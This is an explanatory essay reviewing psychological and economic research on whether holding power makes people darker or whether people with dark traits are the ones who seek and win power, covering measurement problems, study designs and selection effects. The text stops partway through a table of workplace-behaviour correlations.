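# Does Holding Power Cause Dark Traits, or Do Dark Personalities Seek Power?

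## The rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Philosophers, historians and psychologists have long asked why people in power so often seem worse than the people under them. One answer is that power corrupts, and another is that the wrong people seek it. *Interpersonal Power*, a review for management scholars by Sturm and Antonakis, traces the second worry back to Plato, who wanted to keep people who sought power for its own sake out of office. The pattern has some support. *Climbing the corporate ladder and within-person changes in narcissism* (Wille, Hofmans and colleagues, 2019) notes that people in higher posts typically score higher on narcissism. But comparing bosses with everyone else cannot show how the difference arose.

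Wille and colleagues point out that if narcissism grows as people advance, employers who screen candidates for it also have to keep watching the people they promote. Brian Klaas, a political scientist who interviewed former despots and war criminals for the book *Corruptible*, told McKinsey's *Author Talks* that both explanations are true and that they call for quite different remedies.

### Acton's remark

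The best-known line on the subject is "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." It comes from the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* of April 1887, in which Lord Acton and Mandell Creighton argued over how historians should judge the medieval popes who set up and ran the Inquisition. Creighton, an Anglican clergyman whose history of the papacy Acton was reviewing, thought historians should make some allowance for popes and kings. Acton, a Catholic historian and a liberal, replied that any presumption should run against the holders of power and grow with their power, because the judgment of historians had to take the place of the trials those rulers never faced.

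After writing that power tends to corrupt, Lord Acton made two claims in a sentence that people quote less often: "Great men are almost always bad men," even when they have influence but no authority, and authority makes matters worse. He supported these claims with a list of crimes, such as Elizabeth I asking a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, but made no comparison with people who lacked power. His letter is weak evidence about psychology, and he wrote it to propose a rule for assigning blame.

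Creighton's reply, four days later, was closer to a theory. He argued that popes and statesmen were men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by the institutions they represented, and that doing wrong for an institution was still wrong but not quite the same as doing it for oneself. The historian Herbert Butterfield later remarked, in a text available from the online library Eliohs, that Acton's dictum could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one. A ruler is only partly to blame for his actions if the office corrupted him.

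### Power and dark traits

Power is control over outcomes that matter to other people, such as their pay, freedom or safety. A supervisor who can fire a subordinate has power, and so does a pupil who can humiliate a classmate, in an example from the University of Connecticut. Sturm and Antonakis instead define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will, since a charismatic leader can move followers without changing their pay. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, answers that this is influence, not power. Getting one's way with people who remain unpersuaded always takes control over something they want, even if it is only approval. Tost's definition suits the question of corruption better because the abuses people fear are mostly done to unwilling people.

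Structural power comes with a position, whether or not its holder feels powerful. The sense of power is a person's feeling of having influence over others. *It's All About Power* (Korner et al., 2022), which tested a German version of an eight-item questionnaire for this feeling, gives the example of an employee who makes the decisions in a negotiation without any formal post. Tost cites research on the opposite case, people who hold authority but feel powerless, and an experiment in which structural power and the feeling of power had different effects on behaviour. A result from students who feel powerful for twenty minutes may therefore not apply to a minister who feels besieged.

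Dark traits are lasting tendencies to put oneself first at others' expense, and researchers usually study four of them. Dębski, Pałczyński and colleagues (2026), in *Short Dark Tetrad*, describe Machiavellianism as a cynical, strategic and manipulative way of dealing with people; narcissism as self-centredness, entitlement and a desire for admiration; psychopathy as a lack of empathy and remorse combined with impulsive rule-breaking; and sadism as pleasure in other people's suffering. Their questionnaire has 28 statements, seven for each trait, which people rate on a five-point scale. Agreeing that "Flattery is a good way to get people on your side" raises the Machiavellianism score, and agreeing that "Some people deserve to suffer" raises the sadism score. Scores are a matter of degree, so a researcher has to pick a cut-off before classing anyone as "a narcissist", and a high score is not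 a psychiatric diagnosis.

The four traits overlap, and many psychologists think they share a core. In *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) define this core, which they call D, as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or even enjoying harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. They estimated D from 16 traits in 1,676 German adults, then checked how well smaller sets of traits recovered it. Narcissism, in its admiration-seeking form, fitted badly. Among sets of three to six traits, the worst-performing 1% all included it. This matters because much of the research on managers measures only narcissism, and a manager can grow more pleased with himself without growing more willing to hurt anyone.

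Measurement is harder still with people who hold power. Dębski and colleagues warn that respondents are reluctant to endorse openly cruel statements. One narcissism item in their questionnaire reads "People see me as a natural leader", and a newly promoted manager could truthfully agree with it more strongly than before without any change in personality. Chief executives seldom fill in such forms, so researchers look for indirect signs. The French business school emlyon lists several: the prominence of the executive's photograph in the annual report, the use of "I" and "me" in interviews, pay relative to the second-highest earner, and the size of the signature. *Signs of Narcissism?* tested a common index of this kind on 601 workers and 97 managing directors. The index agreed only moderately with a standard narcissism questionnaire. It also shifted when the researchers changed the company's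 financial results in a simulation, which makes it a poor tool for finding out whether success changes character.

Researchers often ask experts to rate politicians' personalities. PsyPost's *Dark personalities in politicians may intensify partisan hatred* describes a survey in which political scientists rated more than 90 leading candidates in 40 elections on statements such as "tends to be callous or insensitive". The experts were judging public figures at the height of a campaign, so their ratings cannot show what a candidate was like twenty years earlier.

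### A passing state, conduct, or a lasting trait

"Power changes people" can mean at least three things. Power might alter a passing state, such as what someone feels, notices and wants while power is on their mind. Approach-inhibition theory, which holds that power turns attention towards rewards and loosens restraint, is mainly about states. Power might also alter behaviour. Or it might alter a trait, so that the person would score differently on a questionnaire months later and behave differently at home or after leaving the job. Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others. An hour-long laboratory study can show a change in state or behaviour, but it can hardly show a change in a trait.

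Conduct is the easiest of the three to misread because it can get worse without any change in the person. Suppose a clerk and a manager are equally honest, and each takes 2% of their opportunities to steal. If the clerk has five opportunities a year and the manager has a hundred, the clerk has about a 10% probability of stealing at least once that year, and the manager about 87%. An auditor who compared only how many clerks and managers stole would wrongly conclude that management attracts or creates thieves.

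According to Leading Blog's summary of Klaas's book, *Corruptible* (2022), opportunity is one of four things that make power look more corrupting than it is. Leaders also face choices in which every option does harm. Some were bad from the start and have become better at it with practice. And the powerful are watched more closely, so more of their misdeeds come to light. Each of the four would make a person's recorded behaviour worsen even if their values had not changed. But none of this rules out power changing character, and Klaas thinks that it does.

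### What each account predicts

On the selection account, people with dark traits are more often in power because they seek it, are chosen for it or hold on to it. Wille and colleagues distinguish seeking power from being chosen for it. People with a grand view of themselves look for high-status roles, and the confidence they show in a short interview resembles what interviewers expect of a leader. On the corruption account, holding power worsens people's character or conduct. On the amplification account, power lets people act on dispositions they already had, good or bad. It could do this most simply by giving them the opportunity, but also by freeing them from other people's disapproval.

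| Account | Before power | In power | After power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Future holders already score higher on dark traits than people who never get a post | Each person's scores stay flat; the darker holders may last longer | Former holders still score higher |
| Corruption | Future holders score the same as similar people | Scores or conduct get worse, and more so with greater or longer power | A changed trait persists; a changed state fades |
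| Amplification | People differ in disposition, but little of it shows | Conduct spreads apart: some behave worse, others better | Conduct draws together again; traits never moved |

If milder people resign and ruthless ones stay, the average ruler with fifteen years in office will be darker than the average newcomer, even though no individual has changed. This case in the table is often confused with corruption, because comparing long-serving rulers with newcomers gives the same result in both.

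A single biography can't separate the explanations either. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) opens with Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Many people abroad first saw him as a reformer who abolished the death penalty in Turkey and strengthened free-speech laws, but from 2013 he imprisoned hundreds of police officers, prosecutors, journalists and generals. The public record is consistent with three explanations: power changed him, he had authoritarian leanings all along but lacked the means to act on them, or he responded to threats, including an attempted coup, that his earlier self would have met in the same way.

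### The same 19% from two histories

An invented example shows why a snapshot of who holds power can't establish that power causes dark traits. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and 5% of them, or 500 people, score above a cut-off for dark traits. One in ten of the other 9,500 applies for a post of authority, or 950 people. High scorers are three times as likely to apply, so 150 of them do. The selectors pick 20% of the ordinary applicants and 30% of the high scorers, who interview well. That fills 190 posts with ordinary people and 45 with high scorers. High scorers now hold about 19% of the 235 posts, even though nobody's personality has changed.

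In a second town, a lottery fills the same 235 posts. About 12 go to people with dark traits, the 5% expected by chance. Over the following years, 15% of the other 223 people develop dark traits, which adds 33 and again brings the total to 45 of 235.

In general, if a share *p* of the population is dark, and dark people are *k* times as likely as others to end up in a post, their share of posts is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). Here *k* is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. If posts are instead filled at random and a fraction *c* of the other holders then turn dark, the share is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Any number of mixtures of selection and change in office can produce the same share. For example, if *k* were only 2, dark people would start with 9.5% of posts, and their share would still reach 19% if about 11% of the other holders then turned dark.

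Two modest biases nearly quadrupled the share of dark people at the top of the first town, so an excess of dark people in power does not show that power changed them. A researcher who surveyed either town only once, even with perfect questionnaires, could not tell which town it was.

### Designs that can separate the accounts

Random assignment removes selection. When chance decides who gets power, those who get it and those who don't are alike on average in ambition, callousness and everything else, so any later difference comes from the power or from something else the experiment introduced with it. The second possibility is a real problem in the many experiments that use power priming, in which participants write about a time when they had power over someone. Sturm and Antonakis object that these participants can guess what the study is about and may then act as they think a powerful person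 would, while people who wrote about the previous day have no such cue. They prefer to give people real control over real money, for instance by letting a randomly chosen participant divide a sum between themselves and others. But power in the laboratory is small and brief, so these experiments can only show how it affects people's states and conduct within the hour.

Repeated measurement can follow people for years, which laboratory experiments cannot. Researchers test people before anyone is promoted, test them again afterwards, and compare those who rose with a matched group who started out with similar scores, ages and jobs but did not rise. The comparison group is needed because personality changes with age anyway. If promoted staff go from 2.8 to 3.0 on a five-point narcissism scale while their matched colleagues go from 2.8 to 2.9, half of the rise would have happened without the promotion,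 and only the remaining 0.1 could be an effect of power. Even that 0.1 may have another cause, because promoted people may differ from their matches in something nobody measured, such as a growing appetite for status that produced both the promotion and the higher score. Knowing the order of events helps, which is why Wille and colleagues tested Belgian graduates three times over 22 years.

Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election. A candidate who wins by thirty votes and one who loses by thirty both wanted the job and both won about half the vote, so which of them takes office is close to chance. Researchers plot a later outcome against vote share, fit one line to the losers and another to the winners, and measure the jump between the lines at the cut-off. That jump is the effect of holding office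 among people who had already sought it, which comparing politicians with the public cannot isolate. The result applies to close races, so we can learn little from it about landslide winners and nothing about men who seized power by force. The method also depends on candidates being unable to manipulate the count to turn a narrow loss into a win.

All three designs separate selection from the effects of power. To tell corruption from amplification, researchers also have to measure dispositions beforehand, test whether the same amount of power changes kind and callous people in different directions, and check what remains after the power has ended. To study selection itself, they need trait scores from before anyone applied and a record of who applied and who was picked.

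### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores within the groups. If narcissism scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the leftover 0.1 points in the promotion example give a *d* of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that 58% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, and a *d* of 0.8 means that 79% do. If the groups did not differ, 50% would.

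Small shifts in the average matter more at the extremes. If "dark" means the top 5% of the population, about 7.4% of a group whose average is 0.2 standard deviations higher (*d* = 0.2) would count as dark. To reach the 19% in the invented towns, the group's average would have to be about 0.77 standard deviations higher, which is a large difference for personality research.

Every estimate of *d* has some error because researchers test a sample and not everyone. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For two equal groups of *n* people and a small effect, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/*n*) either side of the estimate. With 50 people in each group, an observed *d* of 0.2 gives an interval from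 about −0.19 to 0.59, so power might make people slightly better, do nothing, or make them considerably worse. With 1,000 in each group, the interval shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.29. An interval that includes zero does not prove that power has no effect, though a narrow interval around zero comes close to proving it because it rules out any effect large enough to worry about. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side takes about 770 people per group.

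## Do people with dark traits seek power more than others?

In the invented town where nobody's personality changed, people with dark traits were three times as likely as others to apply for a post of authority. Real applicants have to want power, notice an opening within reach, and put themselves forward before anyone can choose them. Modest differences at each step multiply. If people with dark traits were 1.5 times as likely to want power, 1.25 times as likely to then notice an opening, and 1.6 times as likely to then put themselves forward, they would be three times as likely to apply.

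Most of the research is about wanting power. Psychologists and political scientists ask people whether they want it, and economists have started letting people pay for control over a stranger's earnings. We know least about who notices an opportunity to gain power, because surveys and experiments present the opportunity to every participant. Studies of real applicants are closer to measuring who applies, but they leave out everyone who never did.

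### The power motive and political ambition

In the 1970s the psychologist David McClelland proposed that the need for power is one of the main human motives. People with a strong power motive enjoy influencing others and gaining status, and narcissists seem to fit that description. Monahan's (2014) doctoral thesis at the University of Georgia, *The Institutionalization of Narcissistic Leadership Through Leader Attraction and Selection Processes*, cites several earlier studies in which narcissism was associated with a desire for power, status and wealth.

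Part of this link is circular, because wanting power raises a person's narcissism score. In the most popular questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, the statements "I have a strong will to power" and "I would prefer to be a leader" each add a point when chosen.

Studies of political ambition look at something more concrete, the wish to run for office. In *Why Do They Run?*, Blais, Pruysers and Chen (2019) tried to predict this ambition from two sets of traits, controlling for characteristics such as gender and income. One set was the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The other was HEXACO, a general model of personality with six dimensions, including honesty-humility (sincerity, fairness and modesty). Honesty-humility, extraversion and narcissism predicted ambition best. In *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, Peterson and Palmer (2019) also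 found that Dark Triad traits were related to ambition, but emphasised Machiavellianism. More Machiavellian respondents had higher political ambition and were more likely to enjoy particular aspects of campaigning.

How worrying the link between personality and seeking power is depends on which traits explain it. If admiration-seeking narcissism and extraversion explain most of it, politics mainly attracts people who like attention. Horsten and colleagues found that this form of narcissism is a poor indicator of the core that dark traits share, and extraversion isn't a dark trait. The link is much more worrying if Machiavellianism explains most of it, because politics then attracts people who are comfortable manipulating others.

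People in these surveys described both their personality and their ambition, so a boastful person could score high on both just by boasting. An article from Susquehanna University quotes Peterson calling public office "a tantalizing position of power for narcissists", but he acknowledged that the data came from a survey of students. Most students who like the idea of being a senator will never run for office. Peterson left open whether Machiavellian politicians win more often or govern differently.

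Researchers usually report the link between dark traits and ambition as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 means that the darkest 5% of people are about 1.4 times as likely as everyone else to be among the most ambitious 10%. With a correlation of 0.2, they are about twice as likely. A threefold difference, like the one in the invented town, requires a correlation of about 0.34, which would be strong for personality research.

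### Paying to keep power

Bertrand Russell distinguished between wanting power as a means and as an end. A politician who enters public life to pass a particular law wants it as a means, while one who adopts whatever programme will win wants it as an end. Questionnaires mix the two motives. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) reports an online experiment that separated them, with 1,800 people, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Portugal, Poland and Mexico.

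The difficulty is that someone who pays to decide how others are paid may simply care about the result. The researchers therefore began by finding two results between which each participant was indifferent. Participants made ten choices on behalf of two strangers. One option always gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other stranger a smaller amount, *x*, which the software adjusted after each answer. To guide the adjustments, the researchers assumed that a participant values a division as

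*u* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − γ|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two strangers' points and γ is the weight the participant puts on equality. Setting the two options equal gives γ = (*x* − 1000) / (3000 − *x*). A participant who is indifferent when *x* is 1,500 has a γ of one third. Someone who cares only about the total has a γ of 0 and switches at 1,000 points. Someone with a γ of 1 accepts the unequal option only if neither stranger gets less than 2,000.

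The participants then saw the same two options again, this time for two new strangers, and could either choose between them or let another participant choose. Choosing cost up to 500 points in some rounds and earned a bonus of up to 500 in others, on top of a fixed payment of 2,000. Since the participants didn't mind which option the strangers got and the choice was private, anyone who paid to choose was paying for power itself, not for the outcome or for prestige.

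Of the 1,514 people whose point of indifference the researchers could find, 41.4% paid to keep the power, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% gave up money to avoid it. The sums were small, averaging 164 points (about 14 pence out of £1.67) among those who valued power and 94 points (about 8 pence) among those who disliked it. Men and women did not differ. Some participants may not have been truly indifferent, which would give them an ordinary reason to pay. But the 1,005 people who answered the first part with perfect consistency still paid 44 points on average, compared with 50 in the whole sample.

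People who paid more for power put less weight on equality. For each increase of 1 in γ, the amount a person would pay was about 33 points lower. Those who valued power were also more supportive of army rule and of a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, less supportive of democracy, and more conservative on social and economic questions. They scored higher on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy and for dominance over lower-status groups. These relationships are weak. After controls for personality and background, the published coefficients and standard errors imply correlations of about 0.1 or less.

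This profile only partly matches a dark personality. Wanting to dominate lower-status groups is close to a dark trait, but caring little about equality is not necessarily one. A participant with a γ of 0 gives the two strangers the largest possible total, as a utilitarian might. Gomez-Martinez and Herz did not measure narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. They measured the Big Five, the broad personality dimensions that psychologists use most, and found no relationship between paying for power and any of the five, including agreeableness, on which callous people would be expected to score low.

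The researchers also gave participants a power-motive questionnaire. People who paid for power scored higher on it, but the difference faded after controlling for personality and background. The questionnaire also covers status and prestige, which the experiment had removed. People who say they want power may therefore want something rather different from people who pay for it in private, and the ambition surveys measure only what people say they want.

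### What people do with power they have bought

In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let 193 undergraduates at the University of Arizona buy power and watched how they used it. Each student and an anonymous partner started with $12.30. The student could spend up to $2 for the right to change the partner's earnings, at a rate that varied over eleven rounds. At the best rate, $1 let the student raise or lower the partner's earnings by up to $4. In some rounds the student could only raise them, and in others only lower them.

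Gidseg sorted the students by what they did:

| Type | Share of students | Behaviour | Average effect on partner, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and never lowered them | +$0.89 |
| Capricious | 37% | Raised them in some rounds and lowered them in others | +$0.40 |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered them at least once and never raised them | −$1.11 |
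| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or not at all | +$0.08 |

Partners gained about 31 cents a round on average, so the typical buyer did no harm. Malevolent students made up 14% of those who bought power more than once. We can't tell from this whether malevolent people seek power more than others do, because Gidseg could identify malevolence only in students who had bought power. Some of those who kept their money might have been just as spiteful if power had been free.

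Many students seem to have enjoyed the power for its own sake. In a second version of the game, they could change only their partner's points, which were worth nothing, yet benevolent students bought as much power as they did when real money was at stake. In the version with real money, students who bought power left an average of 24% of the range they had paid for unused. A student who wanted only to give a partner an extra dollar could have done it for less.

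Gidseg also collected data on risk aversion, the Big Five, authoritarian attitudes and demographics. The only robust finding was that students who scored higher on openness or agreeableness tended to spend more on power. If callous people craved power over others, agreeable students should have spent less. But Gidseg tested many characteristics at once, used a ten-question personality test, and did not measure dark traits directly, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

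The two experiments differ on how many people dislike power. Gidseg found few who did, while nearly a fifth of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants paid to avoid it. The designs probably explain much of the difference. Gidseg's students could avoid power for free by not buying it, and the test for dislike was bound to miss some of those who felt it.

Both experiments also removed most of what makes power attractive outside the laboratory. Students who bought power ended up poorer, and it brought them no fame or perks such as a bigger office. A Machiavellian who sees power as a route to money would have had little reason to buy any. The results therefore don't rule out that people with dark traits seek real posts more than others do because of the rewards.

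### Police officers seeking promotion

Monahan studied people with a real prospect of promotion to test whether the more narcissistic among them wanted it more. The sample was 203 police officers in a southeastern US state who had applied for promotion, at ranks from corporal to lieutenant. They completed the narcissism questionnaire and rated how likely they were to accept an offer, and to reapply if they did not get one. Monahan expected narcissistic officers to want promotion more because they would care more about wealth, status and power and less about their families.

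Narcissism didn't predict the officers' ambition. Its correlation was 0.08 with willingness to accept an offer and 0.06 with intention to reapply, neither distinguishable from zero. It was also unrelated to family involvement, to valuing wealth, status and power, and to the marks assessors gave them. Valuing wealth, status and power did predict ambition, with correlations of 0.33 for willingness to accept an offer and 0.14 for intention to reapply.

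This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that narcissists seek power, but it is weak. With 203 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.08 runs from about −0.06 to 0.21, and by the conversion above, a correlation of 0.21 would make the darkest 5% about twice as likely as others to be highly ambitious. Every officer had also already applied, so the study would miss the difference if narcissists apply more often but, once they have applied, want the job no more than other applicants do. Officers rated their intention to reapply at 4.5 out of 5 on average, which left little room for narcissists to score higher.

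The narcissism questionnaire also worked badly. Officers' answers to "I see myself as a good leader" and "I am a born leader" had a correlation of only 0.001, and Monahan had to drop 17 of the 40 items. Monahan had told the officers that their answers would not affect the decision, but they were answering on site during a selection process and had good reason to appear modest. Many had also just sat an hour-long test and may have been too tired to answer carefully. The finding about values is more believable, because officers had little reason to hide from an employer that they wanted a job with good pay and prospects.

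### Dishonest students in India and honest ones in Denmark

Researchers can get around guarded answers by giving people a chance to cheat. In a common version, people roll a die in private and the researcher pays them according to the numbers they report. No one can prove that a single report is a lie, but honest rolls average 3.5, so the total over 40 rolls should be close to 140. Someone who reports a total of 180 has almost certainly cheated.

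In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) gave students in India a simple cheating task and found that those who cheated were more likely to prefer public-sector jobs. Students who showed more concern for others were less likely to want these jobs. Among serving civil servants, cheating on the same task predicted corrupt behaviour at work, so the task seems to measure something that carries over into office. Neither attitude questions about corruption nor a game openly about corruption systematically predicted which students wanted government jobs. A study that relied on attitude questions alone would have missed the pattern, which is a reason to be careful with the ambition surveys.

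But in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, Barfort and colleagues found that more honest students were more likely to want to work for the state (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2019). Dishonest students cared more about money and preferred the private sector, where they could expect higher pay.

The simplest explanation is that dishonest people in both countries go where they expect to gain most. A Danish official has few chances to take bribes and could often earn more in a private firm. An Indian student may expect a government job to offer security and a chance to make money corruptly. Barfort and colleagues' evidence on what motivates Danish students supports this explanation for Denmark. For India it is more of an inference, and the two countries differ in many other ways, including the status of government work and graduates' other job options.

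The comparison is also limited as evidence on dark traits, because someone who inflates a die roll for a little extra money is not necessarily callous or manipulative, and many public-sector jobs carry hardly any power. But the link between dishonesty and wanting such a job reverses between countries, which counts against the idea that dishonest people have a fixed preference for public office.

### How rewards and wording change who applies

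If applicants respond to what a post offers, then changing the offer can influence who applies. Barfort and colleagues concluded that higher public-sector wages would attract more dishonest candidates in Denmark, because low pay helps keep them away. Higher pay may not have this effect in a country where bribes are the main attraction. Tougher entrance exams may not help. Hanna and Wang estimated that choosing the most able applicants would leave the average level of dishonesty unchanged.

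The demands of a post also affect who takes it. In Monahan's study, officers who valued wealth, status and power were more willing to relocate, while those closely involved with their families were less willing. Willingness to relocate strongly predicted accepting a promotion. A police force that requires promoted officers to move may therefore unintentionally select for ambition and against close family ties.

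A post's appeal also depends on what its holder can do to people. When real money was at stake, Gidseg's benevolent students bought more power to help than to hurt, and the malevolent ones did the opposite. With worthless points, the malevolent students had no clear preference, which suggests that they wanted to lower their partners' earnings and not just to hold a threat over them. If so, a post with many chances to help and few to harm should appeal less to such people. But this evidence comes from only 20 malevolent students, and many posts require the power to harm, as a judge's does to sentence people.

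Students in Gidseg's experiment bought about the same amount of power and used it in much the same way whether they knew that their partner would see exactly what they had done or would learn only that someone had influenced the payment. Being known to one anonymous stranger is very different from being a famous politician, so this result provides little evidence about whether fame draws narcissists into public life. The wording of an advertisement may also affect who applies, a possibility that later researchers raised about the volunteers for the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners.

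Some people who would use power well may hardly seek it. About a third of Gidseg's "selfish" students bought power exactly once, and all of them used it to raise their partner's earnings. They gave an average of $2.65, more than any other type gave when buying power. Gidseg suggests that people like this may make the best holders of power. But they are unlikely to apply for positions of power, and none of the personal characteristics in the study would have helped a recruiter find them.

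## Do voters and employers favour people with dark traits?

Someone who wants a post usually has to be chosen by a panel, board or electorate, and then allowed to keep it. These two steps can favour different people. A charming bully may do well at interview but lose the job a year later, after colleagues complain.

People who stay in their jobs longer fill more of the posts at any one time. In the invented town, people with dark traits held 19% of posts because they applied more often and interviewed better. If they also stayed for six years on average while everyone else stayed for four, their share would settle at about 26%.

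### Why narcissists look like leaders

Leader emergence means that other people come to see someone as a leader, whether or not that person leads well. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) statistically combined results from earlier studies, covering 18 samples and 3,131 people. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.12 with leader emergence (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15), which rose to 0.16 after correction for imprecise questionnaires and ratings.

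Even an effect this small can matter a good deal when a panel appoints only the applicants who look most like leaders. If the panel appoints the top fifth and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means it picks about 30% of the most narcissistic 5% of applicants and 19% of the rest. The selectors in the invented town had almost exactly this bias.

Real panels may be less biased than this. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, and most of the research used exercises such as the leaderless group discussion, in which people work on a task together and observers or group members rate who led. Among working adults, the corrected correlation was 0.12.

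Grijalva and colleagues explain the link by people's idea of a typical leader as outgoing, dominant and self-confident. Narcissists fit this idea at first meeting because they tend to dress well, move confidently and make people laugh. Training observers doesn't seem to prevent this. In one experiment with managers, narcissists emerged as leaders even when the raters had at least 20 hours of training. But the impression may not last. When the psychologist Delroy Paulhus had groups meet over several weeks, members at first described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining, and by the end as hostile and arrogant. In the meta-analysis, the corrected correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them for longer. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference could be due to chance.

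Much of what selectors respond to is not narcissism at all. Narcissism has a corrected correlation of 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion has one of 0.33 with leader emergence. From these figures one can work out what narcissism adds among people who are equally extraverted:

β = (0.16 − 0.33 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03

Here β is the change in leader emergence, in standard deviations, when narcissism rises by one standard deviation and extraversion stays the same. It is practically zero. Selectors like outgoing people, and narcissists benefit because so many of them are outgoing, so a quiet narcissist has no advantage. An organisation can still end up with more narcissists at the top, but this result suggests it could reduce the problem by giving less weight to how sociable and assertive candidates seem in a short meeting.

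### Psychopathy and boldness

People worry more about psychopathy than narcissism, but psychopathy seems to be even less help in becoming a leader. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and leader emergence. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that people with these tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders" but that there was no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths.

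*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, found a correlation of 0.13 between psychopathy and the number of leadership positions a person had held. Of the three parts of psychopathy the questionnaire measured, fearless dominance (roughly, social boldness and calm under pressure) had the strongest correlation, at 0.15, followed by self-centred impulsivity at 0.09 and coldheartedness at 0.05. Indifference to others' suffering, the part of psychopathy that people most fear in a ruler, was therefore almost unrelated to who had led. Boldness seems to account for much of the link between psychopathy and leadership, as extraversion does for narcissism.

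The link between psychopathy and leadership also depends on gender. Landay and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between psychopathy and leader emergence in men and hardly any in women, and psychopathic women were rated as less effective leaders. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, see a double standard in this and complain that organisations fail to screen out psychopathic men.

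Who chooses the leader may also matter. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathy was related to the number of leadership positions held but not to peers' ratings of informal leadership. Psychopathic people may impress the superiors who appoint leaders more than they impress their colleagues, or they may exaggerate when researchers ask how many positions they have held.

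### Promotion by people who know the candidate

Nevicka and Sedikides (2021), in *Employee narcissism and promotability prospects*, found that supervisors rated narcissistic employees as more suitable for promotion. If narcissists' charm wears off, supervisors who have worked with them for years should be harder to fool than an interview panel. *Narcissists are more likely to gain power at work* (Ellwood, 2021) describes the three studies behind the finding. In the first, with 93 supervisors in the Netherlands and their employees, the link between narcissism and promotability held after controlling for the employee's gender and time in the job. In the second, with another 85 supervisors, employees also reported how much they advertised their achievements, how much they flattered the boss, and how much power they felt they had at work.

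Narcissists' greater sense of power explained their better ratings, but their greater tendency to advertise themselves didn't. Nevicka and Sedikides think that narcissists behave as if they were already in charge, and that supervisors take this as a sign that they are ready for a bigger job. Another possible explanation is that employees who really do make most of their team's decisions both feel powerful and deserve good ratings.

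The third study was an experiment on the effect of acting powerful. In it, 181 British supervisors considered promoting a fictional narcissist whose questionnaire answers suggested either high or low power. They preferred the powerful version. Since both versions were narcissists, this shows that supervisors like signs of power, but not whether they would prefer a narcissist to a non-narcissistic colleague who seemed equally powerful.

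Narcissists may also become chief executives sooner. Paola Rovelli and Camilla Curnis gave 172 Italian chief executives a narcissism questionnaire and reconstructed their careers, as Ellwood (2021) reports in *Narcissists make their way to CEO positions faster than their counterparts*. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 29% more likely to become chief executive at any given point. If ordinary candidates had a 5% chance each year, half would get the job within about 13.5 years. If their chance were 29% higher, half would get it within about 10.4 years.

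But the sample included only chief executives, so the study can show whether the more narcissistic ones rose faster, not whether narcissists are more likely to reach the top. Rovelli and Curnis also measured narcissism after the appointment, so fast promotion might have raised the scores.

### Fourteen years after university

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, avoided this problem by using personality questionnaires that students at American universities had filled in before starting their careers. They traced the students in 2018, 14 years later on average. They studied disagreeableness, the low end of agreeableness in the Big Five. Disagreeable people tend to be quarrelsome, cold, selfish and manipulative. Disagreeableness overlaps with dark traits, but it also covers ordinary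 rudeness, and a blunt person may be honest.

The researchers combined three measures of power: influence over decisions, control over subordinates, and rank in the organisation. In the first study, with 457 people, those who had been one standard deviation more disagreeable as students had 0.045 standard deviations more power, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.14. In the second, with 214 people, the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.15. Extraverts had about a quarter of a standard deviation more power in both studies. Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than very disagreeable or very agreeable people, and disagreeable people had no advantage even in workplaces with a combative culture.

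To find out why, the researchers asked 540 coworkers of the second group how these people behaved at work. The correlations were:

| Behaviour at work | Power | Disagreeableness as a student | Extraversion as a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
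| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

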